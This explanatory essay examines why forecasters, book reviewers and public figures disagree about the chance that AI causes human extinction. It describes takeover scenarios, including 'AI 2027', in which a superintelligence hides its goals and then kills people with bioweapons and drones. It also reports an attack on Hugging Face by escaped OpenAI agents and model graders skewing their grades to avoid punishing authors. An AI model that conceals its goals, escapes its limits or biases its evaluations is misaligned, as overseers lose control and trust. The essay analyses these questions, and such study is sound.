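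The groups also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. They disagreed about when, or whether, AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said never.

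Sceptics argued that it would take another 350 years because the last few per cent of tasks could take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars, and because machines would master physical tasks more slowly than mental ones. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, either because it was too expensive or because societies decided against it. The concerned participants' median was 4%. They replied that a very capable AI wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people, and that AI would soon be doing much of the research needed to improve AI.

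The groups also disagreed about motive. Blake pointed out that nobody has ever tried to kill every cockroach on Earth, most of which never come near a house, and asked why an AI would try to kill every person. The concerned side answered that an AI could wipe people out without wanting them dead, by taking over the land and energy they depend on, just as humans have wiped out animals they had nothing against. Blake's example works best if humans, like cockroaches, could live in places that the AI had no use for.

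A low estimate of extinction risk does not necessarily mean that someone takes the problem lightly. Several sceptics did not think of themselves as relaxed about AI. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another thought the right policy would be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

### Which outcome needs explaining

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will die out within decades, while concerned participants thought it was that people will go on living safely beside something much smarter than they are.

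A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that this affects how people do the arithmetic. Sceptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four such things and each has a 30% chance, the result is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

Teshi's side tends to list what must go right for humanity to survive. If there are three such things and each has a 70% chance, the probability of survival is 0.7³, or about 34%, and the risk is 66%. Both lists can look sensible, but the answers differ eighty-fold because the two sides assume opposite default outcomes.

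Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is also correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, the first of the sceptics' four steps might be that companies build an AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. Once that has happened, the remaining steps might each have a 90% chance instead of 30%. The total would then be 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 22%, which is close to the concerned group's median. The number of steps is therefore a weak argument for a low estimate until someone shows that the later steps would still be unlikely after the earlier ones had happened.

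The sceptics had a better point when they doubted that anyone can reason through many steps about an unfamiliar technology and end up near the truth, however good each step looks. Blake thought that reality usually "overwhelms theory" unless the theory has something like mathematics behind it. Stella, from the concerned group, offered a similar argument on the sceptics' behalf: long arguments that use vague concepts such as "intelligence" and have no direct evidence are often wrong. But predicting that humanity will survive the arrival of superhuman AI also takes a theory, so distrust of long arguments ought to make people unsure. The lowest sceptical estimate at the start was one in a billion, which is a very confident forecast.

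### Why so few people moved

People who start with different probabilities can still disagree after agreeing completely about the evidence. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned participant at 25% both learn something that is ten times as likely to be true in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies each person's odds by ten. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, and the concerned participant's rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe as in the safe one, and two months of discussion rarely produce evidence that strong.

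This is probably the largest part of the explanation for the second project, where people mostly exchanged arguments that both sides already knew. It doesn't explain where their starting points came from, and the choice of participants matters here. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI, so the specialists' median may reflect who volunteered as much as it reflects their expertise. One commenter on the announcement suspected that specialists willing to spend months on such a project were unusually open to strange ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics met deadlines more reliably and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality plays a part, but did not measure it.

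Selection can explain why the two groups' medians differ, but it doesn't usually explain why individuals kept to their estimates. In the 2023 project, it may partly explain that too. The researchers chose sceptics who had just been through a four-month tournament and still held estimates below 1%, so people easily swayed by argument were less likely to be among them.

A less flattering explanation, from Karger and colleagues, is that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially as no outcome would arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. They say the result would be more puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's forecasts of AI risk would be.

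The second finding counts against the believers because it suggests they had a poor sense of how unusual their view was. Their extreme distant forecasts are weaker evidence against them. An unbiased person who thinks AI will be harmless until it overtakes people would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. Sceptics also faced just as little risk of embarrassment if their distant forecasts proved wrong.

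The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This might mean that people with sound judgement worry less, or that people with typical views find it easier to guess what others will forecast.

### The record on AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and AI had done better than almost everyone expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

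| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

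The median specialist had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

In each row, the evidence favours the specialists by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the questions were independent. They aren't, because someone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. Together, the questions probably provide about as much evidence as one or two independent ones would.

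Outside AI, the specialists did worse than superforecasters on some questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to be removing 60 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air, while superforecasters were off by a factor of 32. Specialists may expect rapid change in their own field, which would have made AI specialists look good and climate specialists look bad.

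Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two crude formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A formula that predicts no change would also be right about extinction every year until extinction happened.

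The gap on AI has persisted. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much.

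His own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Experts also greatly underestimated the pace of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved one within two years of the survey.

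Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that sceptics underestimated the pace of progress. He also scored only the questions he happened to find. He does include some results that don't support the case against the sceptics. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

### From AI progress to extinction

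People trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate largely because of their reputation for accuracy. They earned that reputation mainly on questions about world politics that resolve within two years. On AI they have done worse than the specialists, so their record is no longer a reason to prefer their estimate.

Their mistakes also bear on some of their arguments. Several sceptics in the 2023 project said that 2100 was too soon for dangerous AI, or that human-level AI was harder than experts thought. If AI is arriving much earlier than they assumed, some of the danger they placed in later centuries belongs in this one. As a rough illustration, moving all the risk they expected between 2100 and 2200 to before 2100 would raise their estimate of the chance of a bad outcome this century from 7.6% to nearly 20%. That adjustment is extreme, because forecasting test scores five or ten years too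 late doesn't imply being a hundred years late about everything else. Most of those bad outcomes also fall short of extinction.

Faster progress has much less effect on the estimate of extinction itself. The sceptics already thought there was a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. Their reasons for optimism were mostly about the goals such an AI would have, how hard it is to kill everyone and how people would react, none of which a mathematics test measures.

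One of the 33 quick questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. In 2023 the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. By the participants' own estimates, then, one of the most surprising developments since the project ended should have brought the two groups slightly closer together, mainly by reassuring the concerned group.

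The specialists' better record on AI doesn't establish that their 3% is right, either. Knowing how fast a technology will improve is different from knowing whether it will kill everyone, and accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions hardly correlated with estimates of long-term risk. Better forecasters may not help much with a question as unusual as extinction. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to unusual ones.

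Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. Even deadly AI disasters might not lead the groups to agree. When the sceptics in the 2023 project imagined that, by 2030, AI systems had killed large numbers of people in one event and then even more in another, their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 1.3%.

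## A book that readers found compelling or absurd

Participants in the forecasting projects mostly kept their initial estimates, and they considered so many arguments that it was hard to tell which mattered most. This is easier to tell from book reviews, because the reviewers have all read the same argument and most of them explain where they stopped believing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky, who also came up with Pascal's mugging, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build a superintelligence, an AI smarter than all of humanity together, it will kill every human being. The book became a New York Times bestseller despite many negative reviews, according to Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the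 Familiar Face of Eugenics*, which is hostile to Yudkowsky and Soares.

Yudkowsky and Soares are both close to certain that advanced AI will cause human extinction. In a Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5% and that Soares told her "above 95 percent". Soares objected to the word "risk", arguing that nobody in a car speeding towards a cliff talks about "gravity risk".

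### Where reviewers left the argument

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, gives a clear summary of the book's case, which has roughly five parts:

- **People grow AI systems instead of designing them.** Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can look at those numbers and work out how it will behave.
- **Training a system to succeed also gives it goals.** A chess program acts as if it wants to win, and protects its queen because that helps.
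- **The goals will be strange.** Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people ended up craving ice cream and junk food. An AI trained to be helpful could also end up wanting something odd, and keeping people alive might not be the best way to get it.
- **A superintelligence would win any conflict.** It could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes.
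- **Humanity gets only one try.** Engineers can test their methods on weak systems, but the test that counts is on a system strong enough to kill everyone.

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee expects rapid progress in AI and agrees that nobody can reliably give it the right goals. But he doesn't accept that AI would defeat humanity. He argues that living things, wars and elections are so complicated that even a superintelligence would need slow real-world experiments to find out what works. He also points out that the physicists and codebreakers who helped the Allies win the Second World War never took power from Roosevelt or Churchill.

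Kelsey Piper thinks this is where the authors are strongest. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she compares people trying to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid, who know too little about the adult world to see what will give them away. She doubts two assumptions that she says the book barely defends: that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. She was unsure before reading the book whether people could shape an AI's goals, and she was still unsure afterwards.

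Neither Lee's example nor Piper's shows how much power comes from intelligence alone. Parents outwit five-year-olds, but they are also bigger and own the house. Alan Turing was probably cleverer than Winston Churchill, but the gap between them was far smaller than the one between a parent and a small child.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, both worry about AI, but both stop agreeing with the book's argument at the claim that humanity gets only one try. They think this claim depends on AI jumping suddenly from harmless to unstoppable. Alexander complains that the book's fictional takeover starts with an invented technique that produces this jump. Collier found two sentences about such a jump in the introduction and no defence of it anywhere. She argues that people will have more than one chance to get it right if AI improves gradually.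 Yudkowsky replied that his case doesn't need a sudden jump, but Collier disagrees.

They still disagree about the book. Alexander, whose p(doom) is below 25%, recommends it as an introduction, while Collier tells newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts nearly all of it and writes in *Book Review* that he would only add "probably" before "dies".

The attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents in 2026 gives Alexander and Collier some support. It was a serious failure that everyone survived and could learn from, as you would expect if AI becomes dangerous gradually. But the lessons will help only if methods that work on today's agents also work on much stronger ones. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare this hope to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after testing it only on Earth.

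The attack fits less well with Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the most dismissive of these reviews. The reviewer objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which makes every intelligent system an agent by definition. Google Maps, for example, predicts traffic but can't clear it. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but the review also says that language models have "no ability to act in the world" and that the parts of AI agents that plan and set goals are ordinary software that engineers understand. Those descriptions are hard to apply to agents that escape their limits and attack another company.

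The reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes' *Book Review* also doubted that a capable AI must want things, but later published evidence against his own objection. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. About 74% of the grades were good when the models read that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", compared with 3% when they read that a good grade would. The grades evidently depended on something besides the quality of the transcripts. This may have been a reluctance to punish that the models picked up from human writing, which would be a goal of sorts but not an alien one.

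Kraus complains instead that the world in the book's story hardly reacts to AI. Even when the fictional AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful regulation. Kraus thinks job losses, deepfake scams and other visible disruptions could well alarm people before AI gets that far. The authors accept that alarm may grow but expect people to respond badly even then.

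A single serious doubt is enough to undermine near-certainty. Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence, and consider four claims: that it has goals, that those goals are strange, that it is powerful, and that people get only one try. For the chance of extinction to reach 95%, the probabilities of these claims would need to average about 98.7% (0.987⁴ ≈ 0.95), with each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. But someone who gives three of the claims 95% and the other only 30% ends up at about 26%, so a reviewer can think the book fails to prove its case and still be worried.

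### The rabbit and the duck

Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its rival, but this time she couldn't. She found the book alarmingly persuasive, but when she went back to writers who see AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, to which society can adapt, she found them persuasive too. She compares the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, but never as both at once.

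She took this as a clue that the two sides have different worldviews. A worldview, in her account, combines basic assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, predictions and values. The parts fit together so well that a reader may not notice if one is faulty, so she recommends examining each part separately. The other reviewers did roughly this, and most accepted some parts and rejected others.

Collier has better evidence that a worldview influenced the conclusion. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that engineers would design AI by hand, and argued that its values would change drastically as it improved itself. Engineers now grow AI, and he and Soares give this as a reason to expect strange values. The technology and the reason have both changed, but the conclusion has not. That looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove the conclusion wrong, because AI could end up with strange values whether engineers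 design it by hand or grow it.

Samuel's title describes only one side as selling a worldview, but she says the people who expect normality have one too. Forecasters who disagreed about AI also differed on which outcome they thought needed explaining.

### When strangeness counts against a claim

Some reviewers began by explaining why they hadn't ignored the book. Lee wrote that someone who predicts the literal end of the world is normally a kook. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) says that most people who scream that the sky is falling "can safely be ignored". Both made an exception for Yudkowsky, partly because he had influenced the founding of leading AI companies.

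Readers who found the book compelling were overriding the absurdity heuristic, the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds unlike anything familiar. This habit works well only when you would have come across the thing if it were real. If someone tells you that a tiger has lived in your local park for years, the fact that you've never heard of it is excellent evidence against it. If a doctor names a disease you've never heard of, that is hardly any evidence against it, because there are thousands of diseases and most people know only a few. The claim that a superintelligence would kill us is more like the disease, because nobody would have met a superintelligence yet even if the claim were true.

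Unfamiliarity is a stronger reason to doubt some of the details. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds much of the book persuasive, but he doubts the part where the AI releases self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's surface in hours or days. Aaronson writes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "a large part of me still screams out" that there must be practical bottlenecks. People have a lot of experience with how long it takes to build things, and this would be far faster than anything they have seen.

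Two past predictions show how little you can learn from whether a claim sounds absurd. Aaronson recalls that in 2015 reasonable people dismissed as ridiculous science fiction the idea that AI would soon write college essays, solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and become people's friend and therapist. AI now does all of these things. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Both predictions sounded absurd, so you would have needed other evidence to tell which would come true, and evidence of technical progress might have helped. By 2015 neural networks had been getting better at tasks like recognising images for several years, but nobody had built anything close to a nanomachine that could consume the world.

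Alexander thinks people also reject the claim because it would be inconvenient. If it were true it would change everything, so they assume it's false and then look for a respectable reason to reject it. He catches himself doing the same with predictions about falling sperm counts and dying insects. In his view, this habit has prevented many drastic responses to disasters that never came. He gives overpopulation as an example of what can happen without it. Millions of people were forcibly sterilised, and he thinks a truly serious global response would have been far worse. But the same habit led people to dismiss COVID-19 as speculative while it was still confined to China.

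Nobody has time to investigate every predicted catastrophe, so it is reasonable to skip a book because its claim sounds strange and past predictions of doom have failed. Those are weaker reasons to reject its argument after reading it. The failed predictions should still lower a reader's initial estimate of how likely the claim is, but they don't show which step of the argument is wrong.

Piper points out that the companies' plan is as strange as the warning. Several chief executives have said they intend to build machines that surpass people in every way. She thinks most people are calm because they don't believe anyone can or will do this, and that the plan escapes scrutiny because it sounds ludicrous.

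### Gut feeling and explicit belief

In 2008 Aaronson agreed with most of his colleagues that worrying about AI was comically premature. He now wishes he had changed his mind before reality had to "bonk" him over the head. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticized himself for something similar and worked out what it implies.

Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about the danger, at a picnic in 2013. He later came to take the argument seriously and work on it professionally, but it didn't feel real to him. Then a new generation of language models alarmed him, even though they were about as good as he had expected. Since the models hadn't surprised him, the alarm must have come from his gut feelings catching up with his explicit beliefs.

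He considers this an avoidable mistake. Someone who can foresee being more alarmed later should be more alarmed now. His example concerns GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future model. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be frighteningly smart. If it is, you will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

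From a distance, though, a frighteningly smart AI is just a phrase. You might guess that meeting one would raise your estimate only to 20%, in which case you would now say

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

The difference of 24 percentage points comes entirely from failing to predict how you would react.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in a report that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. He had also given a 65% chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then. These figures implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such AI existed (0.05 / 0.65). When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would justify. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

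Sometimes your estimate of a risk can be reasonable even though you predict that you will probably become more worried. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. You also know that if there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. That small rise is rational. If your estimate jumps to 50% instead, either you are overreacting or your earlier estimate was too low.

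The argument works only if your later reaction is likely to be sensible. Carlsmith mentions people with a fear of flying, who know they will expect a crash once they are on the plane but shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk beforehand. He trusts his future self more about AI, because by then he will have seen more of it. But a person who expects to panic just because an AI has a convincing human face is more like the nervous passenger.

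Critics can also object that a gut feeling may reflect years of experience that the argument leaves out and that a person can't put into words. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that intuition deserves trust where events follow regular patterns and people have had enough practice to learn them, as experienced nurses and firefighters have. Nobody has practised with superintelligence, but most adults have met clever arguments for drastic conclusions and seen plans fail because of obstacles that the planners overlooked. Readers who aren't alarmed may be reacting to the kind of argument it is, even if they know nothing about AI.

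Carlsmith accepts part of this. He warns that people who tell you to ignore your gut may be trying to get past important defences. But he also points out that people struggle to believe at a gut level that they will die, even though they will. It seems best to treat a gut reaction as a hint that something is missing from the argument, and then to look for it. Lee did this when he turned a suspicion much like Aaronson's into a checkable claim about slow experiments. If a long search turns up nothing, the feeling deserves less weight.

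Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some people who run AI companies believe AI is dangerous without feeling the danger. In "Making Sense of the Death Race" (*If Anyone Builds It*), they write that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years, but Dario Amodei can calmly give a 10–25% chance of catastrophe for civilisation. They suspect that many who talk like this understand the arguments only in the abstract. That is a guess about other people's minds, and a calm manner is weak evidence for it. Surgeons also stay calm when lives are at risk, and a chief executive who believes that a rival would build the same thing anyway may see little point in sounding desperate.

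### A talk at Harvard

Hearing the argument in person does seem to move some people. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the argument with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections gathered from colleagues and others. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and the analysis covers the 89 whose anonymous answers from before and after the event could be matched.

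Kestin and Soares adapted the question about extinction or severe disempowerment that AI researchers had answered in 2023. They told people to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. People chose one of seven ranges, and the average midpoint of the chosen ranges rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered theirs and 54 gave the same answer.

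The effect depended on how much people said they already knew about the argument:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining participant had heard nothing about it before.) The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people. Still, the overall pattern resembles that of the 2023 forecasting project, in which people who already knew the main arguments hardly changed their estimates. Perhaps an argument affects people most the first time they hear it, or perhaps newcomers are worse at spotting its weak points. The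 survey results are consistent with both explanations.

The audience was also very unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2%, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Their reactions are therefore weak evidence of how a sceptical audience would respond.

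There are other reasons for caution. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed by what they heard. Some of those who answered both may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

Researchers can get around that last problem by assigning people different material at random. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read one of four passages. Three were warnings: a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction, served as a baseline. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*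 (2026) reports an experiment mainly about whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. The researchers added a "Doomsday" group, who read articles about severe dangers to society, to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all. Participants in both studies answered questions straight after reading, as the Harvard audience did after the talk, so the studies can't show whether any change in opinion lasts.

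## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander on imagination

Some readers find that a detailed story about the end of humanity, like Aschenbrenner's, helps them take the danger seriously, while others think it shows only that the writer has a good imagination. In autumn 2026, Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, quarrelled publicly about such stories.

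### A refused debate and a long essay

In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker complained that the list of existential menaces had "ballooned" to include nanobots and robots. He was harsher in a 2023 exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, part of which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. He said that discussions of the threat from AI ignored biology, psychology, the history of technology and everything else outside "the theater of the imagination". He said people start with a couple of assumptions, then add one dubious assumption after another until they are far from anything plausible.

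On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs and reduce a complicated question to two sides. He praised Alexander and said he had never meant to insult him. But he stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips, including people.

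In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but he had wanted one so that he could read Pinker's own words back to him and ask "Really?" after each sentence. On 23 November, Pinker (2026) published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He borrowed "Really?" as the heading for its first part, where he directed the question at "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander had helped to write.

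The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027" in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 hides its real goals while it cures most diseases and ends poverty. It covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the survivors, including those in bunkers and submarines. Robots also scan the victims' brains and store copies, a detail that Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

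After this scene, Pinker reports that Alexander puts the odds of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Those odds cover every way AI could kill everyone, not just the one in the scene. Pinker also points out that the authors' most likely year was 2027, then six weeks away. That was their most likely year for AI to reach human level, and the story puts the killing three years later.

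### What they disagree about

Alexander quotes Pinker's first argument in full. Pinker says that people who fear AI think of intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to an AI that knows everything. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that he needs to assume only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each generation improves on the last, AI will eventually surpass human intelligence unless progress stops first, and he sees no good reason to expect it to stop just below the human level. He adds that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, so their abilities seem to improve together.

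Alexander also reviews Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 they both joined a discussion of why GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two trophies. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Later models could add the trophies, and by October 2026 one of them had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids.

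This is good evidence against Pinker's expectations about AI progress, but it doesn't refute the second half of his argument. A brilliant system would still need experiments to find out which virus spreads unnoticed. The AI in the story has plenty of chances to run them because people trust it to cure their diseases. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people would ever trust an AI that much.

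Pinker also separates intelligence from the desire for power. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his remark that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped humans that way, and intelligence doesn't require that desire. Many who worry about AI would accept this but say it misses their argument that power helps with almost any goal. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to harm them.

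In *Enlightenment Now* Pinker found it odd that an AI could be brilliant enough to take over the world but foolish enough to misunderstand a simple instruction. The investor Marc Andreessen sees the same contradiction, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks his argument down into its premises. Carlsmith's report contains a good answer to this. An AI built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, though it will understand what winning is. Similarly, an AI could understand what people meant and still not want it. This doesn't show that companies will build such an AI.

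In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026) reports that the two also disagree about AI's dependence on people. Pinker is reassured that AI needs chips and electricity that people provide, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. By her account, they agree on a good deal, including that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

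"AI 2027" answers the objection about electricity with factories and solar panels, and the one about people in submarines with drones. A storyteller has to add such details because readers keep asking how the AI would overcome each obstacle. Each detail makes the story easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as told.

### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story more likely than a less detailed claim that must be true if the story is. The Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* illustrates this with two predictions from Joe Biden's presidency. The first was that Kamala Harris would become the next president, and the second was that Biden would be removed from office and Harris would become president. The second can't be more likely than the first, because Harris could also have become president by winning an election.

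Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments in 1983. In the best-known one, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second answer.

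A less famous experiment in the same paper is more relevant to AI. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although requiring a second event cannot raise the probability.

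Researchers have reproduced the fallacy many times, but how common it is depends on how they test for it. Tversky and Kahneman found that 65% of people committed it when asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100 had. In 2010 Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin offered participants a small payment for the right answer about Linda. The error rate fell from over half to about a third, and it fell much further when people could discuss the question in groups of three.

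Discussion may help less when everyone in the group already agrees. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it, and expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

Alexander doesn't commit the fallacy by giving extinction a higher probability than any one story about it. But suppose a reader gives a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, reads "AI 2027", and then gives a 10% chance that it will happen more or less as described. The two estimates can't both be right, but the rules of probability don't determine which one to change. The second may be too high because it came from a story, but the first could equally be too low. Some of the forecasters who considered only the suspension of relations may have given a low estimate because they hadn't thought of Poland.

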